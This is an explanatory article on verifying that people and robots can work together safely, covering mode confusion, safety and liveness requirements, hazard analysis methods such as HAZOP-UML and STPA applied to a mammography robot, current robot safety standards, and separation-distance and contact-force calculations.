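# Verifying that people and robots can safely work together

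## Why the person has to be part of what is checked

In human-robot collaboration, people and robots share a space and a task. For example, a robot arm fetches parts in an assembly cell, delivery carts travel a hospital corridor, or a machine helps someone dress in a bedroom. For most of the history of industrial robots, a fence kept people and robots apart, and engineers could check the robot more or less on its own. Without the fence, the outcome also depends on what the person does, so engineers need to check the *human-robot team*, meaning the people and the robot treated as one system. The methods come from robotics, software engineering and human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines.

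A robot and a worker are assembling a table. The robot's arm picks up a table leg, holds it out and gives a signal. The worker looks at the leg, takes hold and pulls gently, and the gripper opens when the sensors register the gaze, hand and pull. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied this handover in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* because they considered it the most critical part of a shared manufacturing job. The worker can get hurt even if the arm keeps to its speed limit, the gripper holds its rated load, the sensors stay within their stated error and every other component meets its specification.

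A worker may misread a robot's mode. The arm has stopped, so she assumes it is off and reaches past the gripper for a dropped screw. But it is in automatic mode, waiting for a sensor signal, and her hand triggers the sensor. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes a worker crushed by a laser-guided forklift that reactivated while the worker was removing debris from it. Of the 41 deaths Layne counted, 24 involved maintenance, often unjamming or troubleshooting. People go up to a robot when it has stopped doing its job, so a check that covers only normal operation misses them.

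A worker may know that a robot arm is running but misjudge its next movement. She expects it to come straight from the rack, but the planning software has produced a path that swings the arm's elbow out to the side, where her head is. Even if a blow within the permitted force does little harm by itself, it may make her jump back and fall.

The last way develops more slowly. After several hundred good handovers, she stops watching the gripper. Its specification allows one bad grip in a thousand, and the designers relied on her to notice it. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an overview article in a computing journal, notes that as people get used to machines, they grow less cautious, cutting corners and leaving less room.

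A death in a die-casting plant in July 1984 shows how such things combine. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated, and its *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a robot that moved castings from one machine to another in a 27-step cycle of about a minute. An operator with 15 years' experience, who had completed a robotics course three weeks earlier, went inside the safety rail while the robot was running, probably to clean up scrap metal. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel post, stalled against his chest and kept pressing. The investigators mention no malfunction. In an alert that December, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), NIOSH supposed that he had thought the space behind the robot was safe because the arm did not work there.

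The man had broken the rules, and the investigators concluded that his own behaviour may have been the major factor. But anyone who had looked at him and the cell together could have predicted that he would go in. Colleagues had seen him inside before with the robot running, the barrier had gaps of 19 and 32 inches, and his air hose reached every part of the floor. The employer later closed the gaps with a fence.

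### Terms

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written requirements. An inspector who measures a new stair rail against the building code is verifying it. *Validation* means checking that the requirements and the system serve the people who use it, in the conditions in which they use it. Validating the rail would include checking that the eighty-year-old who lives in the house can get her hand round it in the dark, because a rail of the correct height may be too thick to grip.

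A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, the safety case for a ferry carrying forty passengers across a lake in summer does not cover using the same boat at sea in January.

*Trust* is a person's attitude that the robot will do what the person expects of it when something is at stake. *Reliance* is whether the person leaves the robot to act, watches it or steps in. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review of the research, distinguish the two because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect behaviour. A driver may use a parking assistant she distrusts because she is tired, or park by hand despite trusting it because that is quicker. So an engineer cannot learn from a questionnaire about trust whether the worker will be looking when the robot's gripper slips.

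A *mode* is a state of the robot, such as automatic, collaborative or stopped, that determines how it responds to an input. *Mode confusion* is a mismatch between the mode the robot is in and the mode the person believes it is in. A familiar example is typing a password without realizing that Caps Lock is on. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats the resulting errors as joint breakdowns of person and machine, because they occur only when the user has lost track of the mode and the device responds to the same input differently in different modes.

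*Predictability* is how closely the robot's behaviour matches what a person who knows its goal expects. A bus is predictable on its usual route, but not when the driver takes an unannounced detour to the same terminus, even if he drives well.

### Safety and liveness

Engineers distinguish two kinds of requirement by their logic. A *safety* requirement demands that something bad never happens, a *liveness* requirement that something good eventually does. Webster and colleagues have a pair of this sort for the handover: if the person is not ready, the robot shall not hand over the object, and if the person is ready, it shall. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, the pair looks roughly like this:

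always (release → ready)

always (ready → eventually release)

An arrow statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If the robot's power is cut, "release" never becomes true, so the upper line always holds, but the lower line fails if even one worker is ever ready. A robot that does nothing useful can therefore fully satisfy a specification made up only of prohibitions. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* gives the example of a self-driving car joining a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but that is impractical on a busy road.

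This matters for injuries as well as output. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A worker whose robot freezes every time a hand comes near has a similar reason to switch it off or, worse, bypass the sensor. Stopping can also cause harm, for example when a rehabilitation robot holding a patient upright halts halfway through a step.

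"Eventually" is also hard to test, because no test of finite length can refute it. However long the arm has hung there, it might still let go in the next minute. Engineers therefore set a deadline, and Webster's team require the robot to reach a decision within a fixed time. Strictly speaking, the deadline turns the demand into a safety requirement that the robot never takes longer than so many seconds, and a tester with a stopwatch can detect a violation.

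### Realism against coverage

*Coverage* is the share of relevant situations or requirements that a set of tests exercises. It trades off against realism, and no technique is best at both.

Model checking, an automatic search through all states of a mathematical model, has the best coverage. It can establish that the gripper never opens too early in any possible run of the model. But the modeller has to leave things out to keep the number of states small enough to search. Three yes-or-no sensor readings have eight combinations and twenty have more than a million, even without positions, speeds or time. People are especially hard to simplify this much. In the handover model of Webster and colleagues, the person never loses interest, and their gaze, grip and hand position are always right. The researchers chose this deliberately, to examine the robot's reliability, and point out that other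 values could be used. Still, the result doesn't cover what happens when the person looks away or loses interest.

A simulation can run the robot's real control software against a simulated co-worker, with physics that a model checker could not handle, but it covers only a sample of the possible situations. Its realism is also limited. *HRIBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for human-robot collaboration, approximates contact through labels on the hands and rules about how close objects may come, and warns against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

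A user trial involves a real person and a real robot, but it covers only a few dozen interactions, so it can rule out little. A robot that fails one handover in ten has about a 4% chance of completing thirty in a row without a failure (0.9^30). Excluding a failure rate of one in a hundred with 95% confidence takes about 300 handovers without a failure, assuming that each is independent and equally risky. Even that rate is a poor standard. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Trials also often can't include the situations that matter most, because it would be unethical to put a volunteer in them.

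A proof about a modelled person is useful mainly because it forces the engineers to write their assumptions down. They can then test an assumption such as "the worker is looking at the part" in a trial and monitor it with a gaze sensor, with a safe response ready for when it is false. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes this for an assembly cell. Verification there checks whether the interaction rules prevent collisions for every *admissible* sequence of human gestures, so the result depends on which sequences count as admissible. If the real cell then behaves differently from the simulated one, the model of the person is among the things to revise. Even so, there is no typical human to model, and a model that fits a worker in her first week may not fit her in her tenth.

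### Work and home

How far an engineer may simplify the model of the person depends on where the robot is used. In a factory or warehouse, the people around it are adults, and the employer trains them, sets the layout and is responsible for what goes wrong. The handover study assumed a person who has a working familiarity with the robot and intends to complete the task, which is a reasonable starting point for such a workplace.

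It is an idealisation even there. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 robot-related injury claims and classed about three quarters as involving collaboration with the robot. That class is probably broader than it sounds, because the reviewers worked from accident descriptions of one to three sentences, and the claims include back strains from loading parts as well as blows from a robot arm. The figures on temporary staff are stronger evidence. Temporary-agency workers made 114 of the claims, 98 of them while working in manufacturing. These workers often know the workplace less well and get too little safety training.

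Most of an employer's safety controls are missing at home. In 1984 NIOSH recommended fences with interlocked gates, training with refresher courses, and supervisors alert to complacency. A household cannot fence off its kitchen or train toddlers and visiting neighbours. The problem now matters commercially. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots for a home-cleaning service. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose software turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement, lists what such a robot will encounter in a home: furniture that moves, pets, children, elderly people, hot surfaces, and cleaning chemicals. Dropping an object or using too much force in a handover is also more serious when the other person is a child or frail. Hospitals fall between workplaces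 and homes, because trained staff and untrained patients share the same room.

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives an example of a requirement that depends on the people around the robot. In a kindergarten, a robot is told to put a can on a table and places it two centimetres from the edge. A child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls. The robot met the requirement "place the can on the table", so the remedy is to also require a margin of ten centimetres from the edge. Studying the robot alone would not have revealed the need for this margin, because it is there in case a child bumps the table.

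In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus more on physical safety than on social and ethical matters, including users' trust and whether they feel safe.

### Where the methods come from

Much of the vocabulary of modes and trust comes from aviation. As flight computers took over more of the flying, researchers studied airline pilots in simulators. By the early 1990s, they had found that even experienced pilots lost track of the active mode and missed mode changes they had not commanded. Lee and See cite the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take over.

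Factories relied on keeping people and robots apart. The first robot in a car plant began unloading a die-casting machine in 1961, and its successors worked mostly in cages. The first robot-related death in the United States came in 1979, when an arm struck a worker and kept working. According to Layne, half an hour passed before anyone found the victim. Training in the 1980s still assumed that people would keep out, though it already included a warning about modes, which NIOSH wanted every course to stress: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped". Suresh and colleagues report that the US had no guidelines for arms that work alongside people until 2012.

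Computer scientists approached the problem differently. *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, written with astronauts and their robots in mind, combined models of teamwork with formal verification. In 2013 groups in Hertfordshire, Liverpool and Bristol began a project on trustworthy robotic assistants for work and home. *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, by Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, set out its plan. Formal verification would analyse all the robot's choices in a vastly simplified world, simulation would add realism, and trials with users would supply the real human behaviour that the other two methods lack. Several of the same researchers then tried the combination on the handover. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which derives formal requirements for a robot that helps people dress, traces the research from the handover work to service robots and to software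 that monitors the robot and adjusts its behaviour while it works.

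## Finding the hazards and writing requirements that can be tested

Hazard analysis begins on paper, often before the robot is built. A team describes what the robot and the people will do together, looks for points where someone could get hurt, and turns each one into a requirement that a tester can check. Hazards missed at this stage go untested later, because a model checker or a user trial can only examine requirements that someone has written.

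### Describing the task and the people

The description has to include everyone who may be nearby, not only the people who work with the robot. A delivery cart in a hospital corridor passes porters, nurses, a visitor looking at her phone and a patient pushing a drip stand. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid robot accidentally kicking a child in the chest. A team that lists only adult operators has no reason to check whether the robot's foot swings at the height of a child's chest.

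*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of this kind. The team's prototype, MammoBot, has two arms that hold a patient with little upper-body strength in position during a breast X-ray, which staff can't do themselves because of the radiation. The team drew the examination as a diagram of eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and marked each step as automated, manual or a mixture. Radiographers supplied the usual order of work, and roboticists explained what the arms could and could not do. Representatives of a spinal injuries charity described what positioning is like for someone who cannot move freely, and the team added comfort checks and points where the patient can report a problem.

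Next, the team lists the exchanges between person and robot, meaning every message, movement and touch that one side relies on the other to notice. For each exchange, the team asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, early, late or misunderstood. Two families of methods provide procedures for doing this.

### Guide words on an interaction diagram

Chemical engineers have used a structured form of brainstorming called HAZOP (hazard and operability study) since the 1960s. They go through a plant's design with a fixed list of guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe, "reverse" means asking what happens if the liquid flows backwards. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapted the method to robots by applying the guide words to diagrams in UML, a standard notation in software engineering.

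The analysts draw three types of diagram. Use-case diagrams show what people use the robot for and the conditions that must hold before, during and after each use. Sequence diagrams show the messages between person and robot in order, and state diagrams show the robot's modes. The analysts then pair each diagram element with each guide word and decide whether the pair describes something that could happen. If so, they record its effects, severity and possible causes, and a remedy.

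One of Guiochet's examples is a robot that helps patients walk. Suppose that such a robot also helps a patient out of a chair. She grips two handles and signals that she is ready, the handles rise, and the robot switches to walking mode once she is upright. For the step "the handles rise", the guide words might produce these rows:

| Guide word | What could happen | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
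| No | The handles stay where they are | She has started to push herself up and drops back |
| Early | They rise before her feet are under her | The robot pulls her forwards off the chair |
| Late | They rise after she has let go with one hand | The robot lifts her on one side only |
| More | They rise too fast or too far | She loses her footing |
| Reverse | They go down | She tips forwards |
| As well as | The robot also rolls away while lifting | Her feet stay behind |

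For "early", one cause could be that the robot treats any pressure on the handles as a sign that the patient is ready, although people also rest their hands there while they wait. The team rates the risk by combining how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The severity is high because a fall from a half-standing position can break a hip. The likelihood is harder to judge because nobody yet knows how often patients will rest their hands on this handle. Ratings at this stage are estimates, useful for deciding what to fix first.

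The remedy might become this requirement: "The handles shall not start to rise until the patient has given the ready signal and both handles have then carried at least 20 newtons for one second." A tester can check it with a force gauge and a stopwatch. The 20 newtons (roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water) is a guess, so the team would have to test it with patients. The team should also apply the guide words to the new condition. With "no", they would find that the robot never helps up a patient who has one weak hand and never reaches 20 newtons with it.

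Guide words help analysts examine what is in the diagram thoroughly, but provide little help in finding what they left out. For example, a diagram of a die-casting robot moving parts between two machines would have had no line for the operator who went in behind it in 1984. The method is also laborious, since applying ten guide words to forty messages produces 400 questions, many of them pointless. *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interactions* describes how the rows of the resulting table also feed into the safety case for a walking-assistance robot.

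### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to address accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which can be software or people, that give commands and receive feedback. Each controller acts on its own model of the situation, which may be wrong.

In the mammography room, the radiographer is the controller, and triggering the X-ray is the control action. The harm to avoid is needless radiation. The hazard is taking the X-ray while the patient or the robot's arms are still moving, since a blurred image has to be retaken. The feedback is what the radiographer can see of the patient and what the screen shows about the patient's posture.

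In STPA, analysts ask four questions about every control action. What happens if the controller doesn't give it? What if the controller gives it when it is unsafe? What if the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order? What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? For example, if the radiographer never triggers the X-ray, the patient stays in an awkward position needlessly. If the radiographer triggers it before the patient has settled, the image blurs.

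The analysts then ask why a competent radiographer would do this. Stefanakos and colleagues name a rushed workflow, and their list of errors that can occur at any stage suggests other reasons, such as misreading a status indicator or trusting the automation too much. For example, the screen might show that the system has found the patient's posture while she is still shifting her weight, and the radiographer might take this as the go-ahead.

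Finally, the analysts write constraints that address the causes. For MammoBot, the X-ray must stay locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time. To address the misleading screen, the system must also show clearly when a reading is provisional.

The team also ran a guide-word analysis, which found the same early exposure but traced it to a failed interlock or to software that had skipped a check. Repairing the interlock would not fix the misleading screen, or vice versa, which is a good reason to use both methods on the most important exchanges, though doing so doubles the work.

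### What the mammography study found

For the guide-word analysis, Stefanakos and colleagues used a relative of HAZOP called SHARD, which has five guide words: omission, commission (the robot acts without a valid trigger), early, late and value. They tabulated 77 deviations and rated 33 of them as high hazards. With STPA, they identified 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients and rated 19 of them high. They also listed seven common errors that could happen at any stage.

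Few of the STPA entries require a part to fail. Radiographers approve a step too soon, misread the system's state or rely on the automation, while patients move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or fail to communicate that something hurts. The errors are concentrated in the steps where the system detects the patient's posture and where the robot's arms move her.

The team rated seven of the twelve "early" deviations as high hazards, but only two of the fourteen "late" ones: detecting a fault late and reacting late to a request to stop. It rated ten of the other late deviations as only an annoyance. So when in doubt, this robot should wait before starting a movement, but it should not delay ending one.

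"Annoyance" is too mild a word for some of these, however. In one of the ten, the arms hold the patient for longer than necessary, which is uncomfortable and may frighten someone who cannot free herself. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that their scale has only one level for non-physical harm, and that small annoyances can build up into distress.

After the analysis, the team changed all 19 of the original requirements and added eight. The first requirement originally said that the system must respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. Taken literally, this meant the arms had to move within a second even if the patient wasn't ready. In the revised version, the one-second limit applies only from the moment the safety checks have passed. Another requirement already allowed the patient or the radiographer to stop the session at once. Because speech recognition might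 miss the word "stop", the team recommended several ways of stopping, at least one of them independent of the screen software. They also recommended a stop signal that takes little effort, because some of these patients can't easily reach a button.

Training would do little to prevent patients' errors, because a patient encounters the robot only once every three years. The team therefore built the precautions into the system, such as making it wait after every change of posture.

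Some of the new requirements are in tension with each other. After a fault, the arms must move into a posture with low force and low stiffness. But the same analysis lists loss of support while the patient is still leaning on the arms as a high hazard, so someone has to decide how soft the arms may become and how quickly. The X-ray lock has a similar problem. A patient with a tremor may never count as stable, so a strict threshold could exclude some of the people the robot is meant to help.

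Stefanakos and colleagues describe their refined requirements as testable, but several still lack a number. For example, one includes a "minimum stabilisation period" with no length in seconds. The findings come from a modelled procedure and expert judgement, with no patients yet, and the team presents them as a starting point for verification and validation. They argue that the two methods together revealed hazards that either alone would probably have missed. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because the team chose to use STPA only for human actions and SHARD for technical faults.

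### When person and robot both make decisions

A robot that makes its own plans complicates the list of exchanges, because the person and the robot may each be reacting to something the other has already changed. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a method for this situation. ("Left shifting" is an engineering term for doing something earlier in a project.) The paper describes the person and the machine as each running a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds.

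The method has five steps. Analysts first draw both loops in one activity diagram, then mark every point where an action in one loop becomes an observation in the other. They apply a general list of failures to each point, adapt the list to the application, and trace every failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Part of the list covers how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. It also covers whether the system reports a confidence level and whether its performance declines gradually or suddenly at the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Another part concerns the person, who may use the output as the designer intended, use it in some other way, abuse it or ignore it.

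The worked example is an invented air-traffic system that recommends a landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. Larwood and colleagues took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In the example, the recommendation might change every few seconds or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, a controller may stop looking at the recommendations, or may accept them without understanding them. Both reactions can start with the same unstable output, so the analysts have to re-examine the output as well as train the controller.

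For a robot, the equivalent would be an arm that keeps switching which side it will pass on. A standard remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching and switching back, like a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Larwood and colleagues also suggest warning the operator near the edge of the design conditions, and watching for operators who accept or reject an unusual share of the recommendations. The researchers haven't tested whether analysts who follow the method find more hazards than others.

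### Misuse that designers can foresee

Safety engineers expect a designer to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the designer did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. For example, a worker might reach over a light curtain to free a jammed part, or a child might climb on a delivery robot. An action counts even if it breaks a rule. Accident records are a good place to find examples, such as the clean-up inside the safety rail in 1984.

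It helps to ask at each exchange what someone in a hurry would gain by doing it differently. If a worker with a quota is tempted to tape over a sensor because each stop takes ten seconds, shortening the stop may do more for safety than adding another warning sign. In a milder case from MammoBot's analysis, a radiographer who has seen too many alerts skips the start-up warnings. The team responded by blocking the procedure until the checks pass.

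ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the current standard for personal care robots, covers inherently safe design, protective measures and information for use, such as warnings. Engineers normally try them in that order, because a warning only works if someone reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it.

### From a vague clause to a threshold

"The robot shall not move fast near people" sounds sensible, but two testers could watch the same warehouse robot and disagree about whether it complied. A testable version might be:

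*When any part of a person is within 1.5 metres of any part of the robot, no part of the robot shall move faster than 0.5 metres per second. The robot shall slow to this speed within 0.4 seconds of the person coming within 1.5 metres. It may speed up again only after everyone has been more than 1.8 metres away for one second.*

The numbers are illustrative except for 0.5 metres per second, which comes from a Chinese recommendation. Each number, and much of the wording, involves a choice.

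"Any part of the robot" includes the arm, which can swing quickly while the base stands still. The speed limit is relative to the floor, so a person who walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second still closes the gap at 2 metres per second. The team has to decide whether the limit should account for the person's speed. The 0.4 seconds allow for sensing and braking, and a robot travelling at 1 metre per second could cover up to 40 centimetres in that time. The team needs to calculate the separation distance to check whether 1.5 metres is then enough. The difference between 1.5 and 1.8 metres is hysteresis, which prevents the robot from repeatedly speeding up and slowing down when someone stands at the boundary.

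The word "person" matters most. If the clause began "when the robot detects a person", a robot with a broken sensor would pass every test, because it would never detect anyone. As written, the clause counts a missed person as a failure. The team still has to specify which people to test with: an adult standing upright, a worker crouching behind a pallet, someone in a wheelchair, and a child if the robot will work in a public building. It must also specify the load, the floor, the lighting, the directions of approach and the number of runs.

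The team also adds a liveness requirement, such as "with one person walking in the aisle, the robot shall deliver its load within three minutes", because a robot that never leaves its charging station would satisfy all the other requirements.

Passing both tests verifies the robot against its requirements. Validation still has to show that 0.5 metres per second is slow enough for the people in that building, and that they don't stumble when the arm moves slowly but unexpectedly.

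### Where the rules stand

Many requirements come from published standards, which are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. Each standard applies only within its stated scope.

The main standard for factories and warehouses is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A revision was announced in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, who install them in a workplace. In *More safety for humans and machines*, an interview published by the sensor manufacturer SICK, the revision is said to have incorporated a separate specification on contact between people and robots, including its limits on force and pressure.

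Van der Hoeven reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the new American version also replaces "cobot" with *collaborative application*, which means a robot together with its tool, task and workplace, designed so that people can share its space while it works. An arm that moves gently enough to hand over a sponge is no longer safe when it holds a knife, so nobody can certify the arm alone as collaborative. The application does not have to have a fence. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* lists scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives.

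The American version, R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of ISO 10218. The Robot Report wrote in 2025 that the trade association behind it also planned a Part 3, for the companies that use the robots. Part 3 matters for the human-robot team because these companies decide who works in the cell, how much training they get and what happens when the robot jams.

ISO 13482 applies to robots in homes, shops and other service settings. The current edition, from 2014, covers robots for users "irrespective of age or capability". In June 2026 its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase. The new edition extends to professional and commercial service robots and includes conditions for physical contact, but excludes industrial and medical uses. It would therefore not cover MammoBot, even though MammoBot holds a person in its arms.

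Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but it can make robots that have to balance actively, such as most two-legged humanoids, fall on someone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (25785-1) was a committee draft in June 2026, a much earlier stage than the service-robot standard had reached. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it addresses intended use and specified misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. It leaves integrating the robots to a planned second part. Another ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would collect requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it was still a working draft in June 2026.

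Unlike the ISO standards, the European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is law. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. AI Plus Info's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards* notes that the regulation introduces a high-risk category for machinery whose safety functions depend on AI.

China has published six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth specifies a platform for testing in simulation. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the thresholds, based on an interview with E Lei, whose employer led the drafting of the part on movement. A robot must update its reading of its own body at least 200 times a second and be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more without a load. Using one arm, it must grasp a rigid object in at least 90% of attempts, and a soft or fragile one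 in at least 85%.

The recommended maximum speed near people is 0.5 metres per second, about half the speed of an adult strolling. The newspaper also calls this figure a safety "red line", which sounds stricter than a recommendation. The article doesn't specify how close "near" is, so a team that adopts the limit has to choose the distance. According to E Lei, the standards' figures are minimum requirements that robots can exceed. There is reason to exceed them when a robot hands someone a cup, since a 90% success rate allows one failed grasp in ten.

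### What the rules require about people

These thresholds are easy to test partly because they describe only the robot. A laboratory can measure update rates and walking speed without any people in the room. It is harder to write a standard for whether someone understands what the robot is about to do.

Under the EU regulation's annex of safety requirements, manufacturers must take account of the psychological stress that working with a machine can cause. Where relevant, a machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. The regulation doesn't define how many operators have to understand, or how quickly, so manufacturers must set those thresholds themselves.

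Jae-Seong Lee, a South Korean technology policy researcher, also treats the person as part of the system in IEEE Spectrum's interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He grants that the revision of ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but criticises them for containing no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between person and robot.

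The point about enforcement is the weakest, because ISO has no power to enforce anything and governments would have to do that. The point about tests is stronger, although ISO does provide test methods for the 2014 edition in a companion document, *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482 — Part 1*. But the manufacturer selects the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable. If the assessment overlooks how a person with dementia reacts to a moving arm, the manufacturer could follow the document and still not test for it.

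Jae-Seong Lee also asks whose way of walking should be the baseline, and who decides which risks are acceptable. Care robots are often intended for older people, but he sees too few of them in the groups that write the standard. ISO lists formal links between its robotics committee and its committees on ergonomics and assistive products. Those links bring in specialists, but an eighty-year-old with a walking frame would probably notice different things. The walking-speed comparison in the Chinese standard illustrates the problem, because a robot moving at half an adult's strolling pace may still be too fast for her to step aside.

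*Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) had already made this criticism, arguing that policymakers should look beyond physical safety. Standards bodies have begun to prepare for this broader view of safety. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) has a nearly thirty-page chapter on human-robot interaction.

A design team can write its own requirement in the meantime. For a corridor robot, the team might require that at least 18 of 20 visitors who have never seen the robot can tell, two seconds before it passes them, which side it will take. The numbers are as open to dispute as any speed limit, but the team can test the requirement, and a robot that surprises people will fail it.

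## Checking contact force and separation distance

Two main methods keep a moving robot from injuring people nearby. With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot stops before a person can touch it. With *power and force limiting*, contact may happen, but the robot is slow, light and rounded enough that it should not injure anyone. An engineer can calculate some limits before anyone switches the robot on, such as how far from a person it has to start braking and how fast it may be moving if it hits someone.

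### Stopping before contact

A robot needs time to react and brake, and the person keeps walking in the meantime. The gap at which the robot has to begin stopping is called the *protective separation distance*. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, take the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the specification on contact that is now part of ISO 10218:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

- S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped.
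- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it reacts.
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance once it starts to brake.
- C is the intrusion allowance: how far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z is the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption when nothing measures her speed. The robot moves towards her at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The allowances C and Z total 0.2 metres.

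| Part of the sum | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robot's stopping distance | | 0.2 |
| Allowances | | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.3 |

The person's own walking makes up most of the required separation distance, so stopping the robot sooner reduces that distance by more than the reduction in the robot's braking path. With equally hard braking, the same robot needs about 2.6 metres at a speed of 2 metres per second and about 0.8 metres at 0.5 metres per second.

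These figures show a weakness in the example requirement for a warehouse robot, which had to slow to 0.5 metres per second within 0.4 seconds when someone came closer than 1.5 metres. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot up to 0.4, which leaves less than half a metre between them, but the robot still needs about 0.8 metres to stop. The team would have to add a requirement that the robot stop completely at 1.3 metres, or show that contact at the lower speed is harmless.

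The calculated separation distance is only as accurate as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres for a UR10e, a common factory arm, before the allowances for intrusion and the person's position. The calculation uses an arm speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, but an arm braking evenly under those conditions would travel 25 centimetres before stopping. The reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers only two cycles of the arm's controller and leaves no time for the sensor to detect the person. It is safer to measure the stopping time and distance on the real robot, at full speed and with its heaviest load.

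The allowances depend mostly on the sensor. According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, a robot's position is typically known to a tenth of a millimetre, whereas a coarse laser scan locates a person much less precisely. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the intrusion allowance for light curtains as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick therefore needs an allowance of 128 millimetres.

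### Limiting the force of contact

The standard model of a collision consists of two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part is a mass m_H at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the skin and flesh.

After they touch, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. Momentum does not change, so the shared speed is v × m_R / (m_R + m_H). The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had alone. The difference, which the spring has absorbed, is

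½ μ v², with μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring under a force F stores the energy F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives F = v × √(k × μ). To keep the force below a limit F_max, the robot may hit the body part at no more than

v_max = F_max / √(k × μ)

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the same limit, although the last version of the formula they print has the wrong units. ISO's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella et al. show that the limit also holds if the bodies do bounce, because the force peaks beforehand.

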